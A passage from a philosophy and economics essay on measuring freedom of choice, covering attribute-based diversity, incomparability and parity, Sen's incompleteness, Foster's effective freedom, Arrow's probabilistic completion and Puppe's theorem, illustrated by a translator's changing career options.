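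Steiner's formula also reflects a choice to use a ratio rather than a difference. Suppose one person is free to perform 10 acts, another is free to perform 100, and nobody prevents either of them from doing anything. The formula gives both a score of 1. If we subtracted U from F instead, they would score 10 and 100. Cote notes that both formulas respect the principles behind Steiner's proposal, that freedom increases with the acts open to a person and decreases with the acts that others prevent. By themselves, these principles rank two people only when one of them has at least as many open acts and no more prevented acts than the other.

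Carter's measure also fits Ana's case awkwardly, because he thinks only physical prevention makes a person unfree, and nobody stops her from translating contracts for no pay. Losing clients would therefore reduce her freedom mainly by limiting what she could afford to do. Her loss would be easier to detect with the practical substitute Carter suggests, the market value of a person's resources and skills, but we would then be measuring something close to her wealth.

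Klemisch-Ahlert proposed measuring the range of options instead. She treats each option as a point in a space whose axes are measurable characteristics. A new option adds to freedom only if it lies outside the convex hull of the others, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. For free speech, one of her examples, she suggests that freedom depends mostly on which extreme opinions the law allows, and that permitting more moderate ones in between adds nothing. This result is strange because a law that allowed only the extremes would grant as much freedom as one that allowed every opinion.

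Her method also depends on the choice of axes. Suppose Ana could earn 20,000 a year from literary translation, 50,000 from contracts, 35,000 from teaching, 25,000 from editing and 60,000 from an agency. On income alone, her earlier options span 30,000 and her later ones 35,000, so her freedom has increased. A second axis could show the hours a week she would spend writing: 35 for literature, 30 for contracts, 5 for teaching, 15 for editing and 10 for the agency. Her earlier options span 30 hours and her later ones only 10. Klemisch-Ahlert ranks one set above another only if its shape could contain the other's, after shifting or reflecting if necessary. Neither of Ana's shapes can contain the other, because one is wider in income and the other in hours, so the method no longer ranks the two sets. Klemisch-Ahlert acknowledges that her ranking is incomplete.

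### Counting attributes instead of options

The most flexible repair comes from Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, who were thinking mainly about the diversity of species. Instead of counting the members of a set, they list the attributes that its members have, give each attribute a weight, and add up the weights. If λ(*a*) is the weight of attribute *a*, the diversity of a set *S* is

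v(*S*) = Σ λ(*a*), for every attribute *a* that at least one member of *S* has

Each attribute counts only once, however many options share it, so similar options add less. Suppose "travels by road" and "travels by rail" each have a weight of 5, and the colour of each car has a weight of 1. The blue car and the red car together score 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. The blue car and the train score 5 + 1 + 5 = 11, and most people would expect this pair to score higher.

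In a later survey chapter, *Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe show how much a set's measured diversity depends on the list of attributes. In their example, if "mammal" is the only attribute that any of the animals share, whales resemble rhinoceroses and have nothing in common with sharks. If we add "lives in the ocean", whales resemble sharks too, and a collection of whales and sharks becomes less diverse relative to the total value of its members.

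The weights are also a practical obstacle. Any group of options might share an attribute that the others lack, so *n* options could require 2ⁿ − 1 weights. Ana's five occupations could need 31. Judging how different the options are in pairs would be easier, but Nehring and Puppe prove that this is enough only if the attributes overlap in fairly simple ways. They construct two sets of four options, describing each option by four yes-or-no features. In both sets, every option differs from every other in exactly two features. But the options in one set vary on all four features, while those in the other vary on only three. We therefore can't tell from pairwise differences alone that the first set is more diverse.

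Garnett uses an example from Lawrence Crocker to explain why no list of attributes is simply the correct one. Crocker thought that someone who could be a baseball pitcher or a poet is freer than someone who could be a pitcher or a shortstop (another baseball position), and almost everyone agrees. But if we sorted careers by their first letter, pitchers would belong with poets rather than shortstops. We sort them by the kind of work involved because that is what matters to us in choosing a career.

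Judgements of variety are still less controversial than judgements of value. In Garnett's example, people who disagree completely about abortion can agree that a choice between a contraceptive and an abortion is more varied than a choice between two packets of contraceptives. People who classify options in the same way can measure variety without first agreeing on what the options are worth. Ana's case is harder because there are at least two good ways to classify her occupations.

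A translators' association might describe the occupations by the work itself, and a labour ministry by the terms on which people do it. In the following table, 1 means that at least one occupation in the set has the attribute. All attributes have equal weight.

| Attribute | Occupations that have it | Before {L, C, T} | After {T, E, G} |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The work itself** | | | |
| Translating from a blank page | L, C | 1 | 0 |
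| Credit as the translator of a book | L | 1 | 0 |
| Working closely with texts | L, C, E | 1 | 1 |
| Explaining a language to learners | T | 1 | 1 |
| *Total* | | *4* | *2* |
| **The terms of work** | | | |
| A regular salary | T | 1 | 1 |
| Choosing her own hours | L, C, E, G | 1 | 1 |
| Employing other people | G | 0 | 1 |
| *Total* | | *2* | *3* |

Ana has lost variety by the association's list and gained it by the ministry's. Changing the weights would not reverse either result as long as they all stay positive, because her later set loses two attributes on the association's list without adding any, and adds one on the ministry's list without losing any. The results differ only because each list leaves out attributes that the other includes.

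Combining the lists does not settle whether Ana has gained or lost variety. The earlier set has six attributes and the later one five, but neither has all the attributes of the other, so the comparison depends on the weights. Ana has gained variety if employing other people has a greater weight than the sum of the weights for translating from a blank page and being credited for a book. Otherwise, she has lost some or the sets are tied. We could ask Ana for her own weights, but then we would be measuring how well the options suit her, which a count was supposed to leave out.

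Ordinary counting is a special case of Nehring and Puppe's formula. If we give every option one attribute of its own with a weight of 1, and ignore everything that options have in common, the total is the number of options. Someone who counts options has therefore also chosen attributes, and under that choice a red car is no more similar to a blue car than to a train. We can always get a complete ranking by choosing the attributes and their weights, but the ranking of Ana's two sets then depends on our choice.

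## Why some option sets cannot be ranked

There may be a correct way to choose and weight the attributes of Ana's two sets, even though nobody has found it. If there is none, we cannot find out whether she has gained or lost by doing more research on her occupations. Philosophers have studied these possibilities mainly by comparing single options, such as two careers, but most of their arguments also apply to option sets.

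### Four explanations of an unranked pair

One thing can only be better than another in some respect, as Chang (2002) points out in *The Possibility of Parity*. Mozart may be more creative than Michelangelo or worse at chess, but he is not simply better. For Ana's sets, the respect that matters here is how good her opportunities are overall, which depends on what the options are worth to her, how varied they are and how many she has. If neither set seems better in this respect and they do not seem equal, there are four main explanations:

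- *Ignorance.* One set is better, or they are equally good, but we do not know which. Philosophers call this view epistemicism.
- *Vagueness.* "Better" has blurred edges, as "bald" does, and it is neither true nor false that one set is better. Broome (1997) defends this view in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*
- *Parity.* The sets are comparable, but the relation between them is a fourth one, different from better, worse and equally good. Chang calls it being "on a par".
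- *Strict incomparability.* It is false that either set is better and false that they are equally good, and no other relation compares them. This is Raz's view, and according to Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, most philosophers have followed him.

### The small improvement argument

Raz's comparison of a lawyer with a clarinettist relied on what philosophers call the small improvement argument. Chang credits Ronald de Sousa with introducing it. Suppose someone could become a lawyer or a painter, and suppose also that the law firm might pay $1,000 a year more than expected. The argument has three premises:

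1. Neither the legal career nor the painting career is better.
2. The better-paid legal career is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is not better than the painting career.

If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. The better-paid legal career is better than the original legal career but not better than painting, so the original careers are not equally good. Neither is better than the other, so none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equally good) holds between them.

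The slight rise in Ana's literary fees plays the same role for option sets. If L+ is literary translation at the higher fee, {L+, C, T} is better than {L, C, T} but apparently not better than {T, E, G}.

Someone who ranks sets by counting their options can reject this argument. {L+, C, T} still has three options, so on this view it is no better than the earlier set, and the second premise is false. If we instead improved the earlier set by adding an option, such as subtitling films, it would have four options and rank above {T, E, G}, which has three. The third premise would then be false. The argument therefore works only if the worth of Ana's options matters as well as their number.

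### Are we merely uncertain?

An epistemicist thinks that either one career is better or the two are equally good, but that we cannot tell which is true because the careers are so different. On this view, we have no right to assert the first and third premises.

Chang replies with a case where ignorance seems impossible. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of jasmine tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but not better than the coffee. You know everything relevant here, because the question is only how the drinks taste to you.

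An epistemicist could accept this but argue that careers are different, because people can be wrong about which career is better. Chang therefore describes a committee that must decide which of two philosophers, Aye and Bea, has shown more talent in her writings. The members read everything, consult experts and conclude that neither has shown more. They have positive evidence for this conclusion, so an epistemicist who calls it a mistake has to explain why careful people make this kind of mistake so often.

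Chang also gives a version that does not rely on anyone's judgement of a particular pair. It starts with a legal career that pays enough to be clearly better than painting, then lowers the salary until the career is clearly worse. It assumes that a one-dollar difference can't change a career from worse than painting to better. Then at some salary in between, the legal career is neither better nor worse. If it were equally good, adding fifty cents would make it better than painting and removing fifty cents would make it worse. Those two salaries differ by only a dollar, which contradicts the assumption, so the careers are not equally good either. An epistemicist can still reply that one particular dollar does make the difference and that nobody can know which.

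*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes epistemicism as a minority view and uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in occupied France who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. Wang thinks the choice would have remained hard even if the student had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer.

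Ignorance is a more plausible explanation for being unable to rank option sets than for being unable to rank cups of tea. Whether {T, E, G} gives Ana good opportunities depends on whether an agency would find clients, how long schools will need language teachers and what she will want in ten years. Some of her uncertainty about the sets surely comes from not knowing facts like these. But the small improvement argument suggests that she might still be unable to rank the sets even if she knew all these facts.

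### What more inquiry could settle

In 1997, Sen distinguished two kinds of incompleteness, which Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020) discuss in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*. Incompleteness is tentative when we have not yet ranked a pair but might do so with more information or thought. It is assertive when we claim that the pair cannot be ranked, however much we learn. If Ana cannot compare her sets because she has never run a business, she might be able to rank them after a few months in someone else's agency. If she then knows exactly what the work is like and still cannot rank them, she has some reason to think the incompleteness is assertive.

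People can make reasonable choices even when incompleteness is assertive. In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey starves between two haystacks. Sen prefers to read this as a case where the donkey could not rank them. Either haystack would have been better than starving, so the donkey should have taken one. Sen calls such an option "maximal", meaning that no available option is better. An optimal option must also be at least as good as every other. In *The importance of incompleteness* (Sen 2018), he argues that the theory of choice should allow for incompleteness.

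Bellanca and Biggeri (2013), in *Capabilities and Human Dilemmas*, object that Sen pays too little attention to real dilemmas. In their version of the story, an exhausted donkey sees oats down one road and water down the other. It needs both and can reach only one, so either choice will kill it. They think people resolve dilemmas by deciding what kind of person to be, rather than by discovering a ranking. This is a fair point about what choosing is like, and it is compatible with Sen's claim that some pairs remain unranked. It also means that if Ana eventually chooses the agency, we can't infer that the agency was better all along.

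### Vague, on a par or incomparable

Broome argues for vagueness by comparing a series of secure jobs at different salaries with one adventurous career. The best-paid secure jobs are better than the adventurous career, and the worst-paid are worse. For some salaries in between, neither seems better. Raz holds that in this zone it is simply false that either is better. Broome asks what happens at the edges of the zone.

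Broome expects the edges of the zone to be blurred, because nobody could name the exact salary at which a secure job stops being better than the adventurous career. For a job on the blurred upper edge, it would be false that the career is better but not quite false that the job is. Broome thinks this asymmetry is enough to make the job better, an inference he calls the collapsing principle. If you had to award a prize to the greater of two Australians, Exe and Wye, and it was false that Wye was greater but not false that Exe was, you would give it to Exe. The principle implies that if Raz is right about the middle of the zone, the edges must be sharp. Broome finds this incredible and concludes that the whole zone is vague.

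Broome later accepted Luke Elson's counterexample to the collapsing principle, which he describes in his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection *Value Incommensurability*. Elson prefers to holiday in large countries but otherwise does not care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. It is therefore false that Ireland is a better destination than France, and not definitely false that France is better than Ireland. The collapsing principle implies that France is definitely better, but that could be true only if France were definitely large.

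Broome still thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases, and Elson defends the vagueness view without relying on it in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*. In *Incommensurability and vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) shows how a single formal model can include both vagueness and incomparability. In such a model, "better" could be vague at the edges of the zone while options in the middle are incomparable, as Raz claims.

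Chang rejects both vagueness and strict incomparability. Against strict incomparability, she imagines a series of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one called Talentlessi, each slightly different from the one before in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. One small change in a single respect does not seem enough to make two comparable artists incomparable. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, even though neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and they are not equally creative.

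Chang's reasoning looks like the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain at a time never turns a heap of sand into something else. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that it depends on the vagueness of "comparable", just as the puzzle depends on the vagueness of "heap". Chang replies to the general worry about vagueness by looking at how people settle hard cases. If we had to classify a borderline man as bald or not, we could toss a coin. But a coin toss would not be an acceptable way to decide whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, because people who disagree about that have something to argue about.

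Chang limits her argument about comparability to cases where we can balance one consideration against another. Set inclusion does not balance considerations. Under inclusion, {L, C} and {L, T} are incomparable, but the small change of adding contract work to {L, T} makes them comparable, because the enlarged set contains {L, C} and so ranks at least as high. Chang's argument therefore gives us no reason to expect inclusion to rank more pairs. It bears on the broader question of whether Ana's opportunities have become better or worse overall.

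### Why sets are harder to rank than single options

Even if Ana could rank all five occupations, she might be unable to rank sets of them. Suppose she prefers literature to contracts, contracts to an agency, an agency to teaching and teaching to editing. She may still be unsure whether she prefers {L}, which contains only her favourite, or {C, G, T}, which contains three occupations she likes less. Her ranking of the occupations does not determine how to weigh the number of options against their quality.

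Variety can also conflict with quality. {L, C} contains Ana's two favourite occupations, but both depend on clients who want a person to translate from scratch. {G, T} contains two occupations that are less attractive but much less alike. This makes {G, T} better insurance, although {L, C} is better if things go well.

A set also leaves a choice to a later Ana, who may have different preferences. Suppose the later Ana has tired of translating and ranks the agency first, teaching second and literature last. The present Ana would choose literature from {L, T}, while the later Ana would choose teaching. Both would choose the agency from {G, T}. So {L, T} is better by the present Ana's preferences, and {G, T} is better by the later Ana's. Each of them can rank every occupation, but we can't rank the sets without some way to weigh their preferences against each other.

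Kreps's formula solves this by averaging over possible futures, but averaging is controversial when some outcomes cannot be compared. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, describes a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no fixed rate for exchanging them. A lottery gives her an equal chance of gaining four apples and losing two oranges, or gaining four oranges and losing two apples. On average she gains one of each, which she would welcome, so it seems she should want the lottery. Yet she does not prefer either possible result to what she already has. Lederman proves that if preferences are incomplete in enough cases, a standard axiom of decision theory conflicts with the principle that she should want a lottery only if she prefers at least one of its possible results to what she has. Knowing the probability of each future might therefore not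 be enough to rank Ana's sets.

### Aversion to incomparable options

Under set inclusion, adding an option never lowers a set's rank. Arlegi and colleagues model a person who sometimes prefers the smaller set. Suppose Ana cannot compare literary translation (L) with running an agency (G) and does not expect she ever will. In the model, she prefers both {L} and {G} to {L, G}, because having only one occupation available spares her a choice she has no good way to make. This differs from temptation, where a person wants to remove one particular option and keep the other. It also differs from choice overload, because it can occur with only two options.

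Arlegi and colleagues distinguish two forms of this aversion. With intrinsic aversion, any incomparable pair makes a set worse. With instrumental aversion, incomparability between options the person would never choose does not make the set worse. For example, a strict vegetarian with instrumental aversion does not mind if a restaurant adds turkey to a menu that already includes chicken, even if she cannot compare the two, but she does mind if it adds a second vegetarian dish she cannot compare with the first.

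Sen's distinction determines whether the extra option is good or bad. If Ana expects to be able to rank L and G by the time she has to choose, then in the model having both is better than having either one, because she can wait and pick the better. If she expects never to be able to rank them, having both is worse. In the extreme case where she can't compare any of her options, a rule that always ranks the smaller set higher fits both forms of aversion.

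The model shows that these preferences can be consistent, but not how many people have them. It also gives no intrinsic value to freedom of choice, so Ana might be relieved to lose the agency even though she would be less free. Intrinsic aversion also has odd results in large sets, as the paper acknowledges. If Ana gained a new occupation that she preferred to 99 of her 100 existing ones but could not compare with the other one, her set would become worse.

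### What each explanation means for measurement

If we simply do not know how Ana's sets compare, we need more data about the occupations and about what she wants. But the form of a question can affect her answer. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe an experiment about a polluted beach. One programme would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and another would clean it partly for $250,000. When researchers asked 104 people to choose, 48% chose the complete clean-up. They asked another 170 people to name the cost at which the two programmes would be equally attractive, and only 12% of the answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up. A survey can therefore produce a ranking where people have no settled preference. Cailloux and Destercke also mention a proposal for detecting such cases by testing whether people will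 pay a small amount to postpone the decision.

If "better" is vague, more data will not make it precise, so we should use a range of weights. Suppose we score a set by the value of its best option plus *w* points for each option it contains. If literature is worth 10 to Ana and contracts are worth 6, {L} scores 10 + *w* and {C, G, T} scores 6 + 3*w*, so {L} scores higher whenever *w* is below 2. If all reasonable weights lie between 0.5 and 1.5, we can rank {L} higher without knowing the exact weight. If they run from 1 to 3, the order depends on the weight, and we cannot rank the sets. Sen recommends such ranges, and Broome reads each weight in the range as one acceptable way of making "better" precise.

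An official who needs a single number could pick a weight from the middle of the range. If the problem is only vagueness, this is harmless as long as the official admits the choice is arbitrary. If Chang is right and the sets are on a par, the weight is a claim about what matters in Ana's life, and she is entitled to dispute it.

If two option sets are on a par or strictly incomparable, a measure must be able to leave them unranked even when the data are complete. A weighted sum can't do this because, as Wang notes, it always produces a winner or a tie. The usual alternative is to list every option that no other option beats on all counts, but this does not distinguish incomparable pairs from equal ones, or even from pairs where one option is obviously better. For example, the list would include both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, because the second option is better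 on one count, providing cake.

Cailloux and Destercke describe a method that avoids some of these problems. In a simplified version, one option ranks at least as high as another only if it does at least as well on two of three criteria and is not two or more points behind on any. Suppose one option scores 1, 1 and 0, and another scores 0, 0 and 2. The first does better on two criteria but is two points behind on the third, and the second does better on only one, so neither ranks above the other. We would still have to justify the two-point limit, but unlike a weighted sum, this method can record that Ana's sets are incomparable.

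## Rankings that leave some pairs of option sets unranked

We may be able to rank many of Ana's option sets even if we cannot rank her earlier occupations {L, C, T} against her later ones {T, E, G}. An incomplete ranking lets us do this without choosing a weight for every consideration. Economists have proposed several such rankings, which differ mainly in their assumptions about a person's preferences.

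Set inclusion assumes nothing about them. Written formally,

*A R B* if and only if *B* ⊆ *A*

where *B* ⊆ *A* means that every option in *B* is also in *A*. Nothing we learn about Ana's tastes can overturn a ranking by inclusion, as long as extra options do no harm. But inclusion leaves 285 of the 465 possible pairs unranked. To rank more of them, we need to know something about what she wants.

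### Using one preference ordering

Suppose Ana cares about craft and ranks her occupations L, T, C, E, G. The usual economic method compares the best option in each set. It ranks {L, C, T} above {T, E, G} because she prefers literature to teaching. It can rank every pair, but it treats {L} and {L, C, T} as equal. Sen questioned this feature of standard theory in the case of budget sets.

We can take the number of options into account without deciding how much it matters. Under one rule that Foster describes, *A* offers at least as much freedom as *B* only if its best option is at least as good and it has at least as many options. This rule leaves {L} and {C, T} unranked, because L is better than both C and T but {C, T} has more options.

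In 1991, Sen proposed a more demanding rule, which compares the sets option by option:

*A R B* if and only if we can match every option in *B* with a different option in *A* that is at least as good

To apply it, we list the options in each set from best to worst and compare the lists place by place. Ana's craft ordering ranks L above T, T above E and C above G, so her earlier set ranks higher.

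Foster reports that when a person has a strict ordering of five options, inclusion leaves 61% of pairs of option sets unranked, compared with about 15% for Sen's rule and about 10% for the rule based on the best option and the number of options. A single preference ordering therefore removes most of the incomparability, even for someone who also cares how many options there are.

But the ordering has to be the right one. Suppose instead that Ana cares about income, and that her occupations, from highest paid to lowest, are G, C, L, E, T. This order differs from the one in the earlier example about pay. The best later option, G, beats the best earlier one, C. The sets are the same size, so the rule based on the best option and the number of options ranks the later set higher. Sen's rule leaves the pair unranked, because the earlier set's second-best option, L, beats the later set's second-best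 option, E.

### Effective freedom

Ana may not know which ordering she will have in ten years. Foster (2010), in *Notes on Effective Freedom*, a paper he first presented in 1993, proposed a rule for this situation. We start with all the preference orderings that the person might turn out to have. Then

*A R B* if and only if, under each of these orderings, some option in *A* is at least as good as every option in *B*

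The option in *A* can differ between orderings. In effect, we compare the best options under every ordering and rank the sets only if the results agree.

Ana's best options under her two orderings are:

| Option set | Craft ordering: L, T, C, E, G | Income ordering: G, C, L, E, T |
|---|---|---|
| Before: {L, C, T} | L (first) | C (second) |
| After: {T, E, G} | T (second) | G (first) |
| If the agency fails: {T, E} | T (second) | E (fourth) |

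The earlier set is better if she cares about craft and the later one is better if she cares about income, so they are incomparable. Suppose her agency then fails and she cannot start another. Her set shrinks to {T, E}, and her original set is better under both orderings. Inclusion cannot rank this pair, because E was not among her original occupations, but effective freedom ranks the original set higher without any judgement about how much craft matters compared with income.

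Foster also describes the rule using what he calls an effective opportunity set. This contains every option that a set can match or beat under each ordering, whether or not the person has that option. For {T, E, G}, it is {T, C, E, G}. It includes C, even though Ana can no longer translate contracts, because she would rather teach if she cared about craft and rather run the agency if she cared about income. For {L, C, T}, it is {L, C, T, E}. One set offers at least as much effective freedom as another exactly when its effective opportunity set contains the other's. Neither of these effective opportunity sets contains the other, but {L, C, T, E} does contain {T, E}, the effective opportunity set Ana has after the agency fails.

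How many pairs we can rank depends on the orderings we admit. With one ordering, effective freedom compares the best option in each set and ranks every pair. If we admit every logically possible ordering, it becomes set inclusion. With Ana's two orderings, it leaves 106 of the 465 pairs (23%) unranked.

Some option sets can be ranked even when the preference orderings have nothing in common. In one of Foster's examples, Kamala ranks four Bollywood films with different numbers of dance and fight scenes. On some nights she loves dancing and hates fights, and on others the reverse, so her two rankings are exact opposites. She still has more effective freedom with the most dance-heavy and most fight-heavy films than with the two in the middle, because the first pair always includes her favourite of the four.

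Combining two incomparable sets always gives more effective freedom than either set alone. If Ana had kept all her old occupations and gained the new ones, her set would have ranked above both {L, C, T} and {T, E, G}. Her two actual sets are therefore hard to rank only because she lost some of her old occupations.

An option that is never the best under any admissible ordering adds nothing to effective freedom. In {L, C, T}, teaching is such an option, so Ana could lose it without losing effective freedom, even though it would be her best fallback if she cared about craft and publishers stopped hiring. Someone who thinks freedom has non-specific value will object. One remedy is to require that Sen's option-by-option rule hold under every ordering. This ranks fewer pairs, but it still ranks {L, C, T} above {T, E}, because L beats T and T beats E in the craft ordering, and C beats E and L beats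 T in the income ordering.

### Choosing before preferences are clear

Sen proposed a stricter rule in 2002. It looks first for options that are at least as good under all the orderings, and only then compares the sets:

*A R B* if and only if some single option in *A* is at least as good as every option in *B* under every ordering

Whenever Sen's stricter rule ranks two sets, effective freedom ranks them the same way, but effective freedom also ranks some pairs that the stricter rule leaves unranked. For example, effective freedom ranks {L, G} above {C, T} because Ana prefers L to both C and T if she cares about craft, and G to both if she cares about income. Sen's rule leaves this pair unranked because neither L nor G ranks above C under both orderings. It does rank {L, C, T} above {T, E}, because Ana prefers L to both T and E under either ordering.

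The stricter rule does not always rank a set above its subsets, and it may not even rank a set as equal to itself. For example, it does not rank {L, C, T} above {C, T}, because no option in {L, C, T} is at least as good as both C and T under both orderings. With Ana's two orderings, the rule leaves 301 of the 465 pairs unranked, more than inclusion does.

Sen's reason for the rule concerns timing. Effective freedom assumes that people discover their preferences before they choose an option. If they have to choose first, they cannot pick one option for each possible ordering. Foster shows what difference this makes with three of Kamala's films, which have these values for her:

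| Film | If she wants dancing | If she wants fights |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly dancing | 5 | −5 |
| Balanced | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly fights | −3 | 3 |

If Kamala knows her mood before she chooses, she never picks the balanced film, so her effective freedom is the same without it. If she has to book in advance and wants to avoid a bad evening, the balanced film is her safest choice, and losing it matters. Sen's stricter rule does not capture this loss either, because it leaves the two sets of films unranked. To measure it, we would need to know how Kamala chooses when she is unsure.

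Careers fall between these cases. Ana can wait to see how she feels about her work before she takes on another novel. But training as a teacher takes years, and she may have to begin before she knows whether craft or income will matter more. In that case, effective freedom overstates how much flexibility her options give her.

### Arrow's completion by probabilities

The economist Kenneth Arrow agreed that freedom depends on having more than one possible preference ordering. But he thought that for the concept to have any operational meaning, "it must lead to a complete ordering", in a passage that Foster quotes from 1995. His solution applies Kreps's formula to preference orderings. If ordering *j* has probability p(*j*), and u*ⱼ*(*x*) is the utility of option *x* under it, then

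V(*A*) = Σ p(*j*) × max u*ⱼ*(*x*)

and *A R B* if and only if V(*A*) ≥ V(*B*).

Suppose that under each ordering Ana's favourite occupation is worth 5, the next 4, and so on down to 1. Let *p* be the probability that she will have the craft ordering. Her two sets are then worth

Before: 5*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + *p*

After: 4*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − *p*

The earlier set ranks higher only if *p* is above one half. If she is equally likely to have either ordering, the sets tie.

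The result also depends on the utilities, and there is no special reason to space them evenly. If an Ana who cares about income values running the agency at 10 rather than 5, the later set is worth 10 − 6*p*, and the earlier set ranks higher only if *p* is above 6/7. Effective freedom uses only the order of the options, so it needs neither probabilities nor utilities.

Foster proves that one set offers at least as much effective freedom as another exactly when Arrow's rule ranks it at least as high for every possible set of probabilities. After the agency fails, for example, {T, E} is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*. This is less than 4 + *p* for every *p* between 0 and 1, so Ana has lost freedom whatever she is likely to want. Foster also suggests an intermediate approach, in which we consider only a range of probabilities. We can then rank {L, C, T} above {T, E, G} if we are confident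 that *p* lies between 0.6 and 0.9, but not if it could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7.

Another way to complete the ranking, suggested by Foster, is to count the options in each effective opportunity set. Ana's earlier and later sets tie at 4 on this count, while Arrow's rule with *p* at 0.6 ranks the earlier set higher. Both methods agree with effective freedom on every pair it ranks, but they can disagree with each other on pairs it leaves unranked. Even counting the options themselves is a special case of Arrow's rule if every possible ordering is equally likely and the utility of an option is the number of options it matches or beats.

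Averaging also discards information that we may need later. If *p* is one half, literature alone is worth 4, teaching alone 2.5 and the agency alone 3, so literature ranks above each of the others. But teaching and the agency together are worth 4.5, because one is good for craft and the other for income. Someone who knew only that {L} ranked above {T} and above {G} might wrongly conclude that it ranked above {T, G}. This inference is always valid under effective freedom, although it does not arise in this example because effective freedom leaves {L} and {G} unranked.

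In *Freedom and Social Choice*, a later comment on Sen's work, Arrow (2006) pointed out difficulties in the existing analyses of freedom and only mildly supported his own interpretation of freedom as flexibility.

### Puppe's theorem

Arrow treated incompleteness as a defect. Puppe (1995), in *Freedom of choice and rational decisions*, proved that it can be hard to value freedom of choice without it. He considered options that vary continuously in at least two respects, such as jobs with different pay and hours, and asked whether a freedom ranking could meet four conditions:

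- *Agreement with preferences.* Single-option sets rank in the same order as the options they contain.
- *Replacement.* Replacing an option with one that the person likes at least as much never reduces freedom.
- *Minimal value of choice.* Any set with two or more options offers more freedom than at least one smaller set made from some of them.
- *Continuity.* If the options in a set change only very slightly, its rank does not suddenly change.

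If the person's preferences among the options are complete, no freedom ranking meets all four conditions, even if the ranking is incomplete. Someone who values choice and bases freedom on preferences in this way must therefore accept either sudden jumps in the ranking or incomplete preferences.

To see why, suppose Ana is indifferent between job J, which pays 30,000 for 30 hours a week, and job K, which pays 35,000 for 33 hours. Having both must offer more freedom than having at least one of them alone, and since she likes them equally, it must offer more than either. Now consider a series of jobs that she likes exactly as much as J, with pay and hours that get closer and closer to J's. By the replacement condition, any of these can replace K without changing her freedom. J and a job that differs from it by only a penny and a few seconds therefore offer as much freedom as J and K. This conflicts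 with continuity, which requires that the freedom the pair offers approach what J offers alone as the second job approaches J.

On Puppe's interpretation, someone who knows exactly what she wants, and will still want it when she chooses, has little reason to value a choice. If her preferences are incomplete, she has a reason to keep her options open. Her preferences can still be almost complete. In one of his examples, a person prefers one option to another only if the difference in value is large enough to notice, and cannot rank options that are closer than that. One set then offers at least as much freedom as another if it contains every option from the two sets that is not noticeably worse than any other option in them. This ranking meets the four conditions. J and a very similar job are now incomparable rather than equally good, so the replacement condition does not let us swap one for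 the other.

A complete freedom ranking must violate at least one of the conditions. Puppe proved that this is true even if the ranking of sets follows its own ranking of single options. Arrow's rule violates the replacement condition in this form, because how much an option adds depends on which other options accompany it. Puppe also found that no ranking could meet certain stronger conditions, even with incomplete preferences. He thought these conditions less convincing, partly because they include two kinds of continuity that together nearly require completeness.

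The theorem has less force for a short list of occupations like Ana's. Continuity does not restrict options that differ by whole steps, and Sen's option-by-option rule can meet the remaining conditions with a complete preference ordering. Not everyone accepts the replacement condition, either. If Ana slightly prefers the blue car to the train in Pattanaik and Xu's example, the condition implies that {train, red car} offers no more freedom than {blue car, red car}. Puppe replies that people judge the first pair more varied, and therefore freer, largely because they imagine that their preferences could change. If he is right, effective freedom accounts for the example better than a separate measure of variety would, because in some futures Ana might want to avoid cars.

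### Options described on several dimensions

A person's preferences are often harder to find out than the facts about her options. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, describe each option by its scores on several dimensions of life, such as nourishment, mobility and life expectancy. One option dominates another if it scores at least as well on every dimension. They extend this to sets:

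*A* dominates *B* if and only if, for every option in *B*, some option in *A* scores at least as well on every dimension

Effective freedom becomes this ranking if the person might have any preferences that always favor a higher score on each dimension. We need to know which dimensions matter and which direction is better on each, but not how she would trade mobility for nourishment. A set that is better on one dimension and worse on another will often remain unranked.

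Dominated options add nothing to this measure of freedom. Fayard and colleagues give the example of someone who can already walk to work and gains the option of going there on one leg.

To rank the remaining pairs, they propose what they call a compromise measure. With two dimensions, we can draw each option as a point on a chart and shade everything that it dominates, which is the rectangle below it and to its left. The shaded area for a set grows whenever we add an option that reaches noticeably beyond the others. The measure gives each point *a* in this area a value v(*a*), adjusts the value with a second function φ, and adds up the results:

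Φ(*A*) = ∫ φ(v(*a*)) d*a*, over all points *a* that *A* dominates

The function φ represents how the person values freedom. If φ makes high values count for much more than low ones, the result depends mostly on the best options, as it would for someone who saw freedom as a means to good outcomes. If φ reduces the differences between high and low values, a wide spread of moderately good options scores well. The measure never ranks a dominating set below the set it dominates, because the dominating set shades at least as much of the chart.

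In their worked example, v is the sum of the two scores. The dominance rule leaves the following three sets, which I call X, Y and Z, unranked against each other.

| Set | φ = v | φ = v² | φ = √v |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: one option, (10, 3) | 195 | **1,540** | 74.03 |
| Y: eight options, from (1, 8) to (8, 1) | 204 | 1,302 | **83.95** |
| Z: two options, (2, 10) and (5, 5) | **210** | 1,476 | 83.55 |

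Each set comes first under one of the three functions. X contains the single most valuable option, with a total of 13, while Y offers many different combinations, none worth more than 9. The measure therefore makes precise the disagreement between people who value good outcomes and people who value a range of options, but it does not settle who is right. Fayard and colleagues leave for future work the question of how to find out which φ a person would accept. Their general method also becomes impractical for large sets of undominated options, because each additional option roughly doubles the number of calculations.

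### Do incomplete rankings leave too much unranked?

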